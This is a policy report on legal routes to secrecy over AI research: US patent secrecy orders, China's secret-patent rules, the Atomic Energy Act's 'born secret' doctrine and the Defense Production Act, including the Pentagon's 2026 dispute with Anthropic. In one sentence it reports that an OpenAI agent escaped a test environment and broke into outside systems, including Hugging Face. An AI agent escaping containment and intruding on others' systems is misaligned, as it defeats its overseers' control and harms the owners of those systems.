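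### How many orders are there?

The USPTO releases yearly figures, which the Federation of American Scientists has published for many years. The table combines its report for fiscal 2017 with the later figures in the Federation's *Invention Secrecy Activity*. A John Doe order is a secrecy order on a private invention in which the government has no property interest.

| Fiscal year | Orders in effect at year end | New orders | New John Doe orders |
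|---|---|---|---|
| 2017 | 5,784 | 132 | 39 |
| 2020 | 5,915 | 45 | 21 |
| 2021 | 5,976 | 61 | 29 |
| 2022 | 6,057 | 87 | 1 |
| 2023 | 6,155 | 125 | 25 |
| 2024 | 6,471 | 356 | 0 |

New secrecy orders almost tripled in fiscal 2024, and the figures come with no explanation. The Navy requested 168 of them and the Air Force 113. If the zero in the last column is right, none of the increase came from purely private inventions. The John Doe count changes so abruptly from year to year that the USPTO may not always have counted the same way, so the 2020 to 2024 average of about 15 a year is safer to use than any single year's figure.

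Secrecy orders affect a tiny share of all patent applications. In fiscal 1979, according to the House Committee, the USPTO received 107,409 applications, showed 4,829 to defence agencies and issued 243 orders. Of those 243 applications, 200 already carried classification markings when they arrived. The other 43, whose applicants may not have expected an order, were about one in 2,500 of all applications received. Hansen has practised patent law for more than 25 years and has never had a client receive an order.

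There appears to be no publicly known secrecy order on an AI invention. This is weak evidence that none exists, because the published figures are broken down by agency and type of order, not by subject. The Federation of American Scientists (2018) noted that outsiders cannot know the scope of the program while the screening criteria remain unreleased. An AI system for guiding missiles would fit the usual pattern of orders on military technology, and the 94 new orders on classified applications in fiscal 2024 could easily include one. An order on a general training method would be more unusual. The closest precedent is cryptography, which is also mathematics with both commercial and military uses. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* reports hundreds of orders on cryptography patents over the decades.

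### The cryptography disputes of 1978

Two of those orders became public within months of each other, and both came from the National Security Agency (NSA), which breaks foreign codes and protects American ones.

George Davida, a computer scientist at the University of Wisconsin-Milwaukee, invented a device that used advanced mathematics to protect computers from intruders. He had a grant from the National Science Foundation (NSF), the main federal funder of basic science. As was normal at his university, he signed the patent rights over to its research foundation, which applied for a patent in October 1977. In April 1978, Davida, a graduate student and the foundation received a secrecy order in the post. It did not explain why the device mattered to national security, how long the order would last or how to appeal.

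Davida could not see how to obey the order. Students in his office had overheard the phone call in which he first learned of it. A department secretary might have sent his technical report to anyone who asked for it, and he had put some of the material in a grant proposal. The order required him to name the people he had sent the report to, which would have involved his colleagues. He worried that if the material spread, he would have to prove he had not leaked it. The university's chancellor complained to the NSF, newspapers picked up the story, and in June a one-paragraph notice lifted the order.

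The other invention was a voice scrambler that would have kept eavesdroppers from understanding radio and telephone conversations. Carl Nicolai and his co-inventors applied for a patent in October 1977 and received a secrecy order at about the same time as Davida. Nicolai accused the NSA of trying to limit Americans' privacy. The USPTO lifted the order in October 1978, and the inventors received their patent in February 1980.

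Admiral Bobby Inman, the NSA's director, defended the law but admitted problems with how his agency had used it. He called the Davida order a bureaucratic error, since the material was already in the open literature and a middle manager could make the decision alone. He then had a higher-level committee review such requests. NSA officials had disagreed about the scrambler, and Inman said he had chosen secrecy himself, preferring to err on the side of national security.

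Both inventors had publicity, and Davida also had the support of a university. Neither had to win in court. The cases suggest that a well-known AI company could get a questionable order lifted quickly by complaining publicly, although the order would limit what it could say. They are a poor guide to how inventors fare when the public doesn't hear about the order.

### Voluntary review of cryptography papers

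Inman also pointed out that Davida could have avoided the order by publishing in an academic journal. In a speech in January 1979, he complained that the Act gave him only a "very limited possibility" of keeping dangerous inventions secret, because it applied only when someone filed a patent application and was useless once the invention was public. He knew of no law limiting publication of private cryptographic research inside the United States. He told the journal *Science* that he would like powers over cryptography similar to those the government had over nuclear information.

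The NSA also tried to influence the research through its funding. The NSF had been sending the NSA all its cryptography grant proposals for about two and a half years, and in 1980 the NSA offered to fund one by Leonard Adleman, a theoretical computer scientist. The NSF told Adleman that it would pay for only part of his work, and the next day Inman telephoned to say that the NSA wanted to fund the proposal. Adleman did not want the money because he feared that the NSA might later try to classify his results and cut off his funding if he refused.

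Inman had also asked universities for talks. The American Council on Education, which represents them, set up a study group on cryptography, and in early 1981 the group recommended a voluntary system. Authors would send their papers to the NSA before publication. The NSA could ask for something to be changed or withheld, but authors would be free to ignore the request. Davida, a member of the group, dissented. The NSA adopted the system, and some researchers took part.

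A voluntary system could cover AI research that no one files to patent, including the unpublished methods that matter most to frontier companies. But it relies on researchers agreeing with the government about what is dangerous, since an author who disagrees can publish anyway. It also creates little public record.

### What secrecy orders did to later invention

The best evidence on the effects of secrecy orders comes from the Second World War, when the USPTO issued them on more than 11,000 applications. Gross (2022) studied what happened to companies and technologies after these orders in *The Hidden Costs of Securing Innovation*. Orders were most common in fields important to the war, such as radar, electronics and synthetic materials, and the government lifted nearly all of them at once when the war ended. An invention from 1940 could therefore have stayed secret for about five years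 and one from 1945 for only a few months, largely regardless of their merits.

ITIF's *Fact of the Week* (2019) reports Gross's finding that secret patents from 1945 received 15% more citations in later patents than secret patents from 1940. A citation usually means that a later inventor's work was related to the earlier patent, so the difference suggests that the longer secrecy of the 1940 patents reduced the work that built on them. The comparison is not conclusive by itself, because inventions from the start and end of the war may have differed in other ways.

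Gross also found that companies affected by the orders moved their patenting away from the technical fields where orders had been issued, and that this shift lasted until at least 1960, long after the orders had ended. The orders made it harder to bring inventions to market, but they seem to have kept sensitive technology out of public view.

The shift in patenting may be the most important finding for a government considering secrecy orders on AI. If companies react to orders by filing fewer patents in a field, the government sees fewer of their inventions and has less to seal. The effect could be stronger in AI than it was in radar, because an AI company can profit from a training method without patenting it. But the war was unusual, because the government issued thousands of orders and was the main customer for much of the technology. A few orders a year on AI might not change companies'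 behaviour much.

### Would a frontier laboratory apply for a patent?

The Act's main limit is that frontier laboratories have good reasons not to patent their most valuable methods. Wright (2025), in *From Patents to Privacy*, explains why AI companies are turning to trade secrets instead. A trade secret needs no application, costs little and lasts as long as nobody leaks it. A patent can take years, and the technology may be out of date by then. American courts have also become reluctant to allow patents on AI applied to a new field, and look for a concrete improvement in how the AI itself works. Wright adds that training data, model architecture, tuning methods and knowledge of what failed are often unpatentable.

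The laboratory's cheaper training method might well be patentable, since it improves how AI developers build models. But a patent would disclose the method to every competitor, including those in China, where an American patent has no legal force. Competitors could also use the method in their own data centres, where the laboratory would struggle to detect it. The laboratory would therefore probably keep the method secret. *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* observes that companies already leave more and more such insights unpublished for commercial reasons.

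The Act is even less suited to model weights. A patent application describes an invention in words and diagrams, so a company would have no reason to include the weights. An order on the training method would cover what the application describes, but it would probably not stop the company from selling access to a model trained with that method. Whether it stopped the company from releasing the weights might depend on how much of the method experts could work out from them.

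Some AI work would still be caught:

- Universities often patent their researchers' inventions as a matter of routine, as Davida's did.
- Start-ups may want patents to show to investors, and companies that design AI chips or robots sell products that competitors can take apart, so secrecy protects them less.
- Defence contractors apply for patents on work that is already classified, and most secrecy orders fall on applications in which the government has an interest.
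- A second inventor might discover the laboratory's method independently and apply for a patent. An order would bind that inventor, but the criminal penalty covers only people who know about the order, so the laboratory could go on using and even publishing its own version.

Government funding could also make it easier to seal a laboratory's invention under the Act. An agency with a property interest in an invention can ask for an order if disclosure "might" be detrimental, while an order on a purely private invention requires the opinion that disclosure "would" be detrimental. The government often obtains a licence to use inventions from research it funds, but the House Committee could not establish whether such a licence counts as a property interest. A laboratory that accepted even a small federal grant for its training research might therefore be subject to the lower standard.

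An inventor who wants a patent but fears a secrecy order can publish first, because American law gives inventors a year after their own publication to apply. If the laboratory posted its method online and applied a month later, an order would have little left to protect. Nestor argues that Congress weakened the Act in 2013 by widening patent law's exceptions for early disclosure, particularly disclosure abroad. Nestor would narrow these exceptions for inventions under an order and give inventors clearer notice of which subjects are sensitive. But narrower exceptions would only threaten the inventor's patent, so they would have no effect on a company that never wanted one.

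The USPTO considered a broader test in 2012, when it asked for comments on whether to withhold patents whose publication would harm the nation's economic security. That test could have covered almost any leading AI method. The Invention Secrecy Act still refers only to national security.

### How China handles sensitive patents

Article 4 of China's Patent Law also sets out a special procedure for inventions that concern national security or other vital interests of the state and need to be kept secret. "Vital interests" is broader than the American test and could plausibly include economic interests.

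If an invention concerns national defence, China's defence patent office handles it under regulations that the State Council and the Central Military Commission issued in 2004. The civilian patent office, the China National Intellectual Property Administration (CNIPA), examines other sensitive applications in secret. CNIPA can decide that an ordinary application needs secrecy even if the inventor did not ask for it. Staff from the defence patent office also regularly look through ordinary applications and can convert one into a defence application if CNIPA agrees. An application from a private AI company could therefore become a defence patent even if the company had never dealt with the military.

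Both Chinese offices grant patents on secret inventions, whereas the USPTO withholds them. A defence patent lasts 20 years, but its owner cannot sell it to foreigners and needs official approval to transfer it to anyone else in China. The defence patent office sets the compensation and pays it when it issues the certificate. Under the 2015 provisions on science secrets, a company may seek a secret patent on a discovery classified at one of the two lower levels if the body that classified it approves. Top secret discoveries cannot be patented.

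Article 19 of China's Patent Law also requires anyone who wants to patent an invention made in China abroad to ask CNIPA for a confidentiality examination first. The rule depends on where the work was done, so it covers a foreign company's laboratory in Beijing as well as a Chinese company's. Under rules in force since January 2024, CNIPA normally has two months to warn an applicant that the invention may need secrecy and four months to reach a decision, and it can extend each period by two months. If the applicant hears nothing in time, they may file abroad. An applicant who skips the examination cannot get a Chinese patent on the invention, and can face discipline or prosecution if the foreign filing reveals a state secret.

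China publishes much less than the United States about how often it uses these powers. When CNIPA grants a secret patent, its public notice gives only the patent number and two dates. The defence patent office announces its patents in an internal bulletin. In 2017 it released information on more than 2,300 declassified defence patents, its first large release, but that figure does not show how many remain secret or how many began as private applications. China does not appear to publish regular figures comparable to the USPTO's, and there appears to be no publicly known case of CNIPA sealing a private company's AI invention.

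The Chinese laboratory has the same commercial reasons as the American one to avoid patents, but avoiding them would protect it less from secrecy orders. China's duty to submit a discovery for classification applies even if no one wants to patent it, while the United States has no equivalent duty for a purely private discovery. The patent system also gives Chinese officials a second chance to notice an invention that its owner did not submit.

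## Could AI research be secret from the moment it exists?

The United States treats only information about nuclear weapons and the materials that go into them as secret from the moment anyone produces it. No American law does the same for AI research. If Congress passed one, the hypothetical laboratory's cheaper training method would be secret as soon as its staff wrote it down, even if they never filed for a patent, signed a government contract or spoke to an official.

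### How nuclear information becomes secret

The Atomic Energy Act of 1946 moved the American atomic bomb programme from the army to a civilian agency, the Atomic Energy Commission. It also created a category of information called Restricted Data, which covered all data on making or using atomic weapons, producing fissionable material (the uranium and plutonium that bombs and reactors use), and generating power from that material. A new Act replaced the 1946 Act in 1954 and is still in force with amendments. It added weapon design to the definition and widened the wording on materials to include fusion fuel. The Department of Energy now does the commission's work on secrecy.

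Information that fits the definition of Restricted Data is secret from the moment it exists, without anyone deciding to classify it (Quist 2002, *Classification Under the Atomic Energy Act*). The government's only remaining formal power is to declassify it. Officials call such information "born classified" or "born secret". In practice, the department's staff still have to judge whether a new finding fits the definition.

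The Act also applies whether or not the government owns or controls the information, so it lacks the condition that protects the American laboratory under the executive order. It lets a private citizen work out how to build a bomb, but forbids them from telling anyone who lacks authorisation. Someone without a security clearance could even produce information that they were then not allowed to possess.

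Congress made the category this broad partly because it could not find a workable narrower one. The first draft, from December 1945, would have left basic science free and restricted only related technical information. One witness told senators that the two ran together "in indescribable confusion". News of Soviet spying in the United States and Canada then made legislators want tighter control, and the final text covered nearly everything.

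Later rules made secrecy less automatic. Under regulations from 1998, information that private people generate becomes Restricted Data only if the Secretary of Energy or the deputy secretary personally says so in writing. The secretary first did this in June 2001, for a process that separates isotopes with lasers. Under an older rule, research on new ways of separating isotopes, which can also be used to enrich uranium, stays unclassified until it shows a "reasonable potential" for producing practical quantities of nuclear material.

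### Declassification and enforcement

The 1946 Act let the commission release information only if publication would not harm "the common defense and security". Since 1954 the test has been whether publication would create an "undue risk", which leaves officials more room for judgement. Congress relaxed the test because companies wanted to build nuclear power stations. The 1954 Act also requires officials to keep reviewing what they could release. If information mainly concerns the military use of weapons, the energy and defence departments can together move it into a separate category. This category is called Formerly Restricted Data, although the information in it is still classified.

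For decades officials believed that they could not make nuclear information secret again after declassifying it. They came to regret some of their releases from 1955 to 1978, particularly after India's nuclear explosion in 1974. In 1981 Congress allowed the Department of Energy to control some declassified weapons information. Since 1998 the department has also been able to treat new findings in a declassified subject as Restricted Data, unless those findings have already spread widely.

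The Attorney General can ask a court for an injunction against anyone who is about to violate the Act. After a disclosure, prosecutors can seek fines and imprisonment if the person intended to injure the United States or had reason to believe the data would be used to injure it. Mark and Scher report that such prosecutions are very rare, because a trial can force the government to reveal more of the secret. Prosecutors tend to use the Espionage Act instead, as they did in 2008 against Ben-Ami Kadish, whom they accused of giving Israel documents that included Restricted Data.

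The government has often restricted publication and research just by asking. In March 1950 the commission objected to parts of an article on the hydrogen bomb in *Scientific American*. The magazine cut several sentences and destroyed 3,000 copies it had already printed. In the 1960s the commission asked four companies to stop their private research on enriching uranium with gas centrifuges, and all four did.

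### The Progressive refuses

*The Progressive*, another magazine, did not give way. In 1979 it planned to publish "The H-Bomb Secret", an article by Howard Morland, who had interviewed scientists and Department of Energy employees. Morland had used only unclassified sources, but he had combined them into an explanation of how a hydrogen bomb works.

The government asked a federal court in Wisconsin to stop publication. It accepted that the underlying science was public but argued that the danger lay in concepts "never heretofore disclosed in conjunction with one another". On this view, a writer could create Restricted Data just by combining public facts.

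Judge Robert Warren agreed, with some apprehension, and granted a preliminary injunction, which stops someone from acting while a case is pending. He reasoned that freedom of speech could not protect information destructive enough to end everyone's lives and, with them, their freedom of speech. He also made it easy for the government to show intent. According to Zhang and Henderson, in *AI “Born Secret”?*, the court seems to have assumed that the publisher had reason to expect harm once the government showed that the information was potentially harmful.

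Then a newspaper, the *Press Connection*, published a letter containing essentially the same information. The injunction no longer protected anything, so the government dropped the case and the court lifted the injunction. No higher court ever decided whether it was constitutional, and Judge Warren's decision does not bind other courts. When Quist wrote, this was still the only case in which the government had sued a private party for refusing to keep Restricted Data secret.

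### Could an AI model contain nuclear secrets?

The existing Act might cover some AI models because of what they can reveal about nuclear weapons. Zhang and Henderson of Princeton University argue that a model may be communicating Restricted Data if it gives a user instructions for building a nuclear bomb. Even if the model assembled the instructions from public sources, that would not protect the developer, since Morland had done the same. The Secretary of Energy or the Nuclear Regulatory Commission could use a subpoena to have the model's outputs evaluated if they suspected a problem.

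The argument affects closed and open-weight models differently. The developer of a closed model runs it on its own servers and can filter the answers, so perhaps only the outputs would be secret. Filters on an open-weight model are much less reliable because users can remove them. If users could extract nuclear secrets from such a model, Zhang and Henderson think the weights themselves might be Restricted Data from the moment training added the information. Releasing them would then violate the Act.

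Under this reading, the developer's staff might need security clearances to keep working on their own model. They could not easily remove the secret information, because researchers largely do not understand which weights store which information. The developer might also not know that the weights were secret until somebody tested them.

A prosecutor would still have to show intent or reason to believe that the data would cause injury. Zhang and Henderson suggest that companies' safety warnings could help prove this. In October 2024, for example, Anthropic wrote that models were substantially closer to posing real risks in areas including nuclear weapons.

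No court appears to have tested the argument, and developers have a good reply in the 1998 regulations. Under those regulations, information generated by a private model would not become Restricted Data until the secretary or deputy secretary signed a determination. That rule is hard to reconcile with Zhang and Henderson's claim that weights could be secret from the moment of training. The secretary could sign before a planned release, but would first have to know what was in the model.

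Even if Zhang and Henderson are right, the Act would not cover the hypothetical laboratory's training method, which is not data about nuclear weapons or materials. The Act could cover the laboratory's model if users could get bomb designs out of it. The model's ability to break into networks would not bring it under the Act.

### Could Congress write a similar law for AI research?

Making AI research born secret would require a new statute. Mark and Scher find no existing law that lets an agency classify private AI research, and they think courts would reject an attempt to interpret an older law as allowing it. In *West Virginia v. EPA* (2022), the Supreme Court required clear authorisation from Congress before an agency could settle a question of major economic or political importance. In *Loper Bright v. Raimondo* (2024), it told judges to stop deferring to agencies' readings of unclear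 statutes. A new law would have to state clearly that an agency could classify AI research, though it would not need to name every secret subject.

The First Amendment is the larger obstacle. A classification law would be a prior restraint on any part of AI development that counts as speech, and Mark and Scher mainly use *Bernstein v. US Department of State* to work out which parts do. Bernstein wrote an encryption program as an academic project in the 1990s, and the government required a licence under its arms export rules. He argued that this stopped him from teaching and publishing his work, and a district court agreed that the software was speech. On appeal, the Ninth Circuit did not extend that ruling to object code, the version of a program that a machine runs and people do not normally read. The Supreme Court never heard the case, so the question is still open nationally.

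Mark and Scher therefore expect the First Amendment to protect training algorithms but probably not model weights. Engineers write the algorithms in readable programming languages, discuss them with each other and learn similar ones in graduate courses. Weights are more like object code, since they may be trillions of numbers that nobody discusses one by one. Courts might protect a company's research somewhat less than a university's.

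This is a problem for a born-secret law, because research is mostly ideas and algorithms. To stop a publication, the government would have to show that it would surely cause "direct, immediate, and irreparable" damage. Mark and Scher take that test from the Pentagon Papers case of 1971, in which the government failed to stop the *New York Times* from publishing a classified Defense Department study. Classification alone did not bind the newspaper, so the government had to seek a court order and justify it.

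Judge Warren thought the hydrogen bomb article met the test, and nobody disputed the destructive power of hydrogen bombs. Mark and Scher wrote in September 2025 that AI had not yet demonstrated anything similar. The government has more evidence now. In July 2026, according to Tech Policy Press' *July 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (2026), an OpenAI agent escaped from a test environment and broke into several outside systems, including the AI software platform Hugging Face. But that harm came from a running system, while a paper on cheaper training does no damage until somebody reads it, obtains enough chips, trains a dangerous model and misuses it or loses control of it. A judge might find that many steps too many to call the damage immediate.

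An agency would also have to update its list of secret methods quickly. Under ordinary American procedure, White House review of a proposed rule can take 90 days, public comment takes another 30 to 60, and a final review can take 90 more. Mark and Scher want Congress to exempt AI rules from these steps, though they say existing exceptions for military matters and emergencies might apply.

A voluntary scheme would avoid the constitutional problem, and physicists ran one before the United States entered the Second World War. From June 1940, a committee under the physicist Gregory Breit reviewed papers on nuclear fission before publication. It circulated sensitive papers to a small group, on the understanding that journals would eventually publish them with their original dates so that authors kept the credit. The scheme depended on researchers agreeing to take part, as did the National Security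 Agency's later review of cryptography papers.

### Has anyone proposed it?

Apparently, no bill or public agency proposal from 2025 or 2026 would make AI research secret from the moment it exists. *Нейросети приравняли к атомной бомбе* (SecurityLab, 2026) reported that, at a conference in Washington, CIA director John Ratcliffe likened the abilities of the most powerful models to digital nuclear weapons. He supported tighter control over the models but did not call for classifying research.

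Most of the recent proposals would make developers reveal more, at least to the government:

- A 2025 bill would require frontier developers to hand over code, training data and model weights on request, according to Biometric Update's *Bill before Congress would push federal oversight into frontier AI*.
- Senator Mark Warner introduced the Secure AI Development Act in July 2026, which Tech Policy Press describes as a framework for testing frontier models before deployment.
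- Representatives Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan introduced a bill that would require independent audits and transparency reports, according to the Washington Examiner's *Bipartisan AI oversight bill introduced in House*.
- *A Safety and Security Framework for Frontier AI* (2026) borrows from nuclear regulation, but it would have the government publish hazard levels and the safeguards that each level requires.

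The proposal closest to the Atomic Energy Act is the ATOMIC Act, which Representatives Celeste Maloy and Sara Jacobs sponsored in 2026. It would have the Department of Energy's laboratories test the largest developers' systems for nuclear risks before public release, according to KSL's *Can we keep AI from risking national security?* (2026). The bill was still a proposal in August. It counts "the generation of restricted data" as an AI nuclear incident, so its sponsors evidently share Zhang and Henderson's view that a model can produce such data. If the bill passed, the department's testers could give the secretary the evidence needed for a written determination about a private model, but the bill would not make training methods secret.

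### How well does the nuclear comparison hold?

Mark and Scher set out a case for classifying AI research, though they do not say it should be a priority. They compare chips to fissile material and advances in algorithms to nuclear science. Secrecy could keep dangerous methods from rogue groups and foreign rivals. Nine states have nuclear weapons, and no non-state group is publicly known to have any. Mark and Scher think born secrecy may have contributed indirectly to this. De La Bruyère (2025) credits the 1954 Act with helping the United States to lead in both civilian and military nuclear technology. But Gibbons (2026), in *The Manhattan Project Mindset*, thinks nuclear analogies are leading AI policy astray.

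The secret category would be harder to define for AI than for nuclear weapons. A nuclear bomb is a specific object, and physicists can say roughly what information helps to build one. Even so, Congress could not separate nuclear science from nuclear engineering in 1946. An AI law covering every method that makes models more capable would include a large part of computer science. A much narrower law would have to describe dangerous discoveries before anyone had made them.

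The 2025 bill and the ATOMIC Act both identify advanced AI by the amount of compute used in training, with a threshold of 10²⁶ operations. This can work for models, but a method has no fixed amount of compute. The hypothetical laboratory's discovery would also undermine the threshold for models, because a model that used to need 2 × 10²⁶ operations would now need 2 × 10²⁵, well below the threshold.

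Supporters could copy the rule on isotope separation. AI research would stay open while it was only an idea and become secret once tests showed, for example, that it cut training costs by a set amount at full scale. The laboratory's method would clearly qualify. But the rule would miss methods that researchers had published before anyone tested them at scale, and those would be hard to withdraw.

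AI also differs from nuclear technology in who develops it. During and after the war, nearly all American nuclear information originated in government projects. Under the 1946 Act, the government controlled every stage from uranium mining to finished weapons and owned almost all the fissionable material. Private companies now build most advanced AI, as noted in a *Foreign Affairs* article that Minval Politika republished in Russian. A born-secret law would impose secrecy on employees who had never agreed to it, and they might need clearances to continue their research.

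Supporters can reply that the law would only have to cover new discoveries. The basic science behind the atomic bomb was also public before the Manhattan Project, and the government still tried to keep later work on the hydrogen bomb secret. That is a reasonable answer for a breakthrough that one company has not yet shared. But scarce materials made nuclear secrecy easier, as Mark and Scher acknowledge. They expect much lower physical barriers for AI, and a researcher can share a method from a personal computer.

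Secrecy would also complicate civilian uses. Companies could not build nuclear power stations without Restricted Data, so in 1955 the commission began issuing permits for access to it. De La Bruyère approves of this combination of private business and central federal oversight. A similar system for AI would need far more permits, because the same training method can improve a medical tool, a translation service and a program that attacks networks. Wider access also creates a security risk. Some of the nuclear information that the government declassified for industry later helped other countries pursue nuclear weapons.

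Secrecy can also slow the country that imposes it. Leo Szilard, the physicist who had led the pre-war effort to stop publication on fission, told senators in 1945 that keeping research teams apart had delayed the American bomb. He thought the United States could otherwise have had it before the invasion of Europe, though this was one participant's guess. Another witness said that staff at the Oak Ridge uranium plant learned about the risk of an accidental chain reaction only because a scientist from Los Alamos happened to visit. Quist doubts that the danger was real, since the staff already knew of the risk and later measurements showed their equipment was safe. Still, AI companies that could not discuss secret methods with each other might find it harder to share warnings about them.

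Finally, other people can make the same discovery. Zhang and Henderson cite John Aristotle Phillips, a Princeton undergraduate who designed a nuclear weapon on paper from public information in 1976. The government classified his work. Rediscovery could be much easier in AI, where competing laboratories work on the same problems and already own the chips to test their ideas. Unlike someone under a patent secrecy order, a second inventor would receive no warning that the method was secret. If that inventor were in China, the law could not in practice be enforced against them. The secrecy might even attract attention. A Russian nuclear expert noticed how few papers on the atomic nucleus American journals published in 1940 and 1941, and correctly suspected that the work had become secret.

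The supporters' argument could hold even if secrecy only delayed rivals. German physicists might have run a very different nuclear programme if they had seen the unpublished American measurement of carbon. If the laboratory's method gave the United States a tenfold saving for even a year, a government might value the delay highly. The argument is weaker for small improvements, which other laboratories could find within months. It is also weaker if AI systems become good at rediscovering secrets. Zhang and Henderson raise this possibility for nuclear information, and suggest that governments might then do better to control later steps than to restrict the information.

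### What can China do with an administrative list?

China can designate a whole category of research as secret without passing a new law. Its secrecy bureau and the relevant ministry could add methods for training large models to a secrecy catalogue, and no court would consider whether this was a prior restraint. They could also use the provisional procedure to make a single discovery a state secret in about four weeks, without relying on the catalogue.

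The Chinese system is less automatic than the American system for nuclear information, because an authorised person still has to classify each discovery. This may make little difference to a Chinese laboratory, which has to protect a qualifying result until that decision is made.

China therefore has a much easier legal route than the United States to making a whole field of AI research secret, but it is unclear whether China has used it. There appears to be no public catalogue entry on general AI training methods, though catalogues can be secret, so an entry could still exist. Chinese companies have also continued to release model weights, which suggests that any such entry does not cover everything they do.

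## Can either government compel an AI company to serve it?

Both China and the United States have laws that can force a private company to help with national security. The main American law, the Defense Production Act (DPA) of 1950, lets the president put government orders ahead of other customers' orders and demand information from industry. The DPA does not impose secrecy, so a company that receives an order can normally talk about it. Chinese law requires companies to help the intelligence services and to keep that help secret.

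### What can a president demand?

Congress passed the DPA during the Korean War. The original Act contained seven sets of powers, according to Taxpayers for Common Sense, a group that monitors federal spending. One let the government requisition property, but Congress allowed that power to expire in 1953. A president therefore cannot use the Act to seize a data centre, but can still use it to direct much of what the owner does with the data centre.

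In *The DPA Modernization Act of 2026* (2026), the Congressional Research Service describes the three remaining parts of the Defense Production Act. Title I lets the government compel companies to accept its contracts and put them first. Title III lets it offer them loans, purchases and subsidies. Title VII covers voluntary agreements with industry and the power to demand information, among other things.

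Government buyers regularly use priority orders under Title I of the Defense Production Act, including for software. *What the Defense Production Act Can and Can't Do to Anthropic* (Rozenshtein, 2026) explains that under such an order, an AI company would process the government's requests to its model before other customers' requests, but would give the government the same product as everyone else.

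Title I also gives the president a much broader power to make any capable company accept a contract, and to allocate materials, services and facilities "upon such conditions" as seem necessary for national defence. During the Korean War the government used the allocation power to ration aluminium and copper. James Baker, a former military appeals judge whom Rozenshtein cites, found that presidents have barely used it since. It might let the government reserve part of an AI company's computing capacity for the military.

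According to the Congressional Research Service, the president must make two findings before using Title I. The material must be scarce, critical and essential to national defence, and the government must be unable to meet its needs without appreciable hardship in the civilian market. An AI model is hard to call scarce, because a company can copy software at almost no cost, but the chips that run it fit that description better. A company that wilfully disobeys an order commits a crime punishable by a fine of up to $10,000, up to a year in prison, or both.

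Under Title VII, officials can require reports, inspect records and premises, and take sworn testimony. They must first define the purpose of the inquiry and make sure that no agency already has adequate data. If the company asks for confidentiality, officials may not publish what it submits unless the president finds that withholding it would be contrary to the interest of national defence. This rule does not stop the company from publishing the information itself, whereas a secrecy order on a patent application bars the applicant from disclosing the invention.

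Voluntary agreements let competing companies plan together for national defence with some protection from antitrust law. In June 2026 President Trump delegated this power to the defence secretary to address munitions shortages, as CBS News reported in *Trump invokes Defense Production Act to boost weapons manufacturing*. Frontier AI laboratories appear to have no such agreement.

### Is the Act in force?

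Most of the DPA expires on 11 December 2026. It was due to expire on 30 September, but Congress extended it in a stopgap spending law (Congressional Record, 2026). The House passed the law by 370 votes to 48, and the president signed it the next day, according to GovCon Wire's *New CR Blocks New Defense Production Starts*.

Another short extension of the DPA is plausible. In *Stuffed Agenda, Unfinished Approps* (2026), the law firm Akin reported on 3 December that the White House budget office was preparing for a stopgap until 31 March. The stopgap would extend the Act only if Congress included it again.

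Congress has renewed the DPA at least 53 times and has twice let it lapse in the last 40 years, most recently in October and November 2025. A lapse would suspend the power to issue new compulsory orders and demand information. The provisions on voluntary agreements have no expiry date.

A pending bill, H.R. 7688, would extend the Act to September 2031 and limit the president's use of Title I priority powers to addressing a declared national emergency, a natural disaster or a public health emergency. The House Financial Services Committee approved the bill 41 to 0 in April 2026, but it had no Senate counterpart as of August. The limit might not restrict a determined president much, since the president declares national emergencies.

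### How could a supply law hide AI work?

The DPA could make AI development less visible even though it is not a secrecy law. If the government used an allocation order to take most of the capacity available for a model, the company might have to stop selling it to the public. Outsiders would still know the model existed, but without user reports and independent tests they would learn much less about later versions.

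A priority order can also support a project that is already secret. The contract's secrecy terms would bar the company from disclosing the work, and the DPA would require the company to do it. Other customers might notice only slower service.

Demands for information make a private laboratory more visible to the executive branch, but the public sees nothing if officials keep the submissions confidential and classify their own analysis of them. A voluntary agreement could have a similar effect if laboratories used it to share unpublished methods with each other and with the government.

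A president might try to use the phrase "upon such conditions" to order a company to say nothing about an allocation of its services, or even about the technology itself. No court appears to have ruled on such an order. The company could argue that Congress never clearly authorised the order and that it was a prior restraint on its speech.

Apart from demands for information, these are possibilities rather than recorded uses of the DPA on frontier AI.

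### The reporting duty of 2023

President Biden used the DPA's information power on AI in Executive Order 14110, signed in October 2023. Developers had to report on training runs that used more than 10²⁶ operations, or more than a lower threshold if the model was trained mainly on biological data. They had to cover their training activities, how they protected the model weights, and the results of tests in which staff tried to make the model misbehave. Owners of very large computing clusters had to report the clusters too.

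The duty applied to privately funded work, even if the company had no government contract. It therefore gave officials information about development inside companies that the classification rules could not provide. But the order did not entitle the public to see what companies reported to the government.

Republicans called the requirement "overreach", and President Trump revoked the order on his first day back in office, 20 January 2025. This ended the reporting programme but left the DPA power behind it intact. Rozenshtein thinks Biden's use of the DPA makes it harder for AI companies to argue that it doesn't cover them at all, although requiring companies to report is much milder than requiring them to supply the government.

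### The Pentagon's ultimatum to Anthropic

In February 2026 the Trump administration threatened to use the stronger power against Anthropic, which makes the Claude models. The company already worked for the Defense Department, and its usage policy restricted what the military could do with Claude. According to a company court filing described in The Vanguard USA's *Anthropic seeks D.C. Circuit rehearing on supply chain label*, the department demanded in September 2025 that the model be available for "all lawful uses". Anthropic agreed to drop every restriction except those on mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare. In January, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth ordered officials to put "any lawful use" language into all the department's AI contracts within 180 days.

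Hegseth met Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, on 24 February and gave him until that Friday to agree. Axios' *Hegseth gives Anthropic until Friday to back down on AI safeguards* reported that the Pentagon threatened either to declare the company a "supply chain risk" and cut ties, or to invoke the DPA to make it adapt the model to military needs. Claude was then the only AI model in the military's classified systems, and a defence official told Axios that "we need them and we need them now".

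Rozenshtein points out that the two threats are hard to reconcile. A DPA order would rest on the claim that Claude was essential to national defence, while a supply-chain designation treats Claude as a danger to national defence.

The dispute also affected who could see how the military used AI. A company that forbids certain uses has a reason to ask whether they are happening. Pentagon officials claimed that Anthropic had raised concerns with Palantir, a defence software company, over the use of Claude in the American raid that captured Venezuela's president, Nicolás Maduro. Amodei denied it. A supplier whose terms allow any lawful use has less reason to ask, so an outside check on secret work may disappear without any change to secrecy rules.

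### An existing service or an altered model?

Rozenshtein separates two demands the government might have made under the DPA. It could have demanded the existing Claude model without the contract's restrictions on use, or ordered Anthropic to retrain Claude to stop refusing certain tasks.

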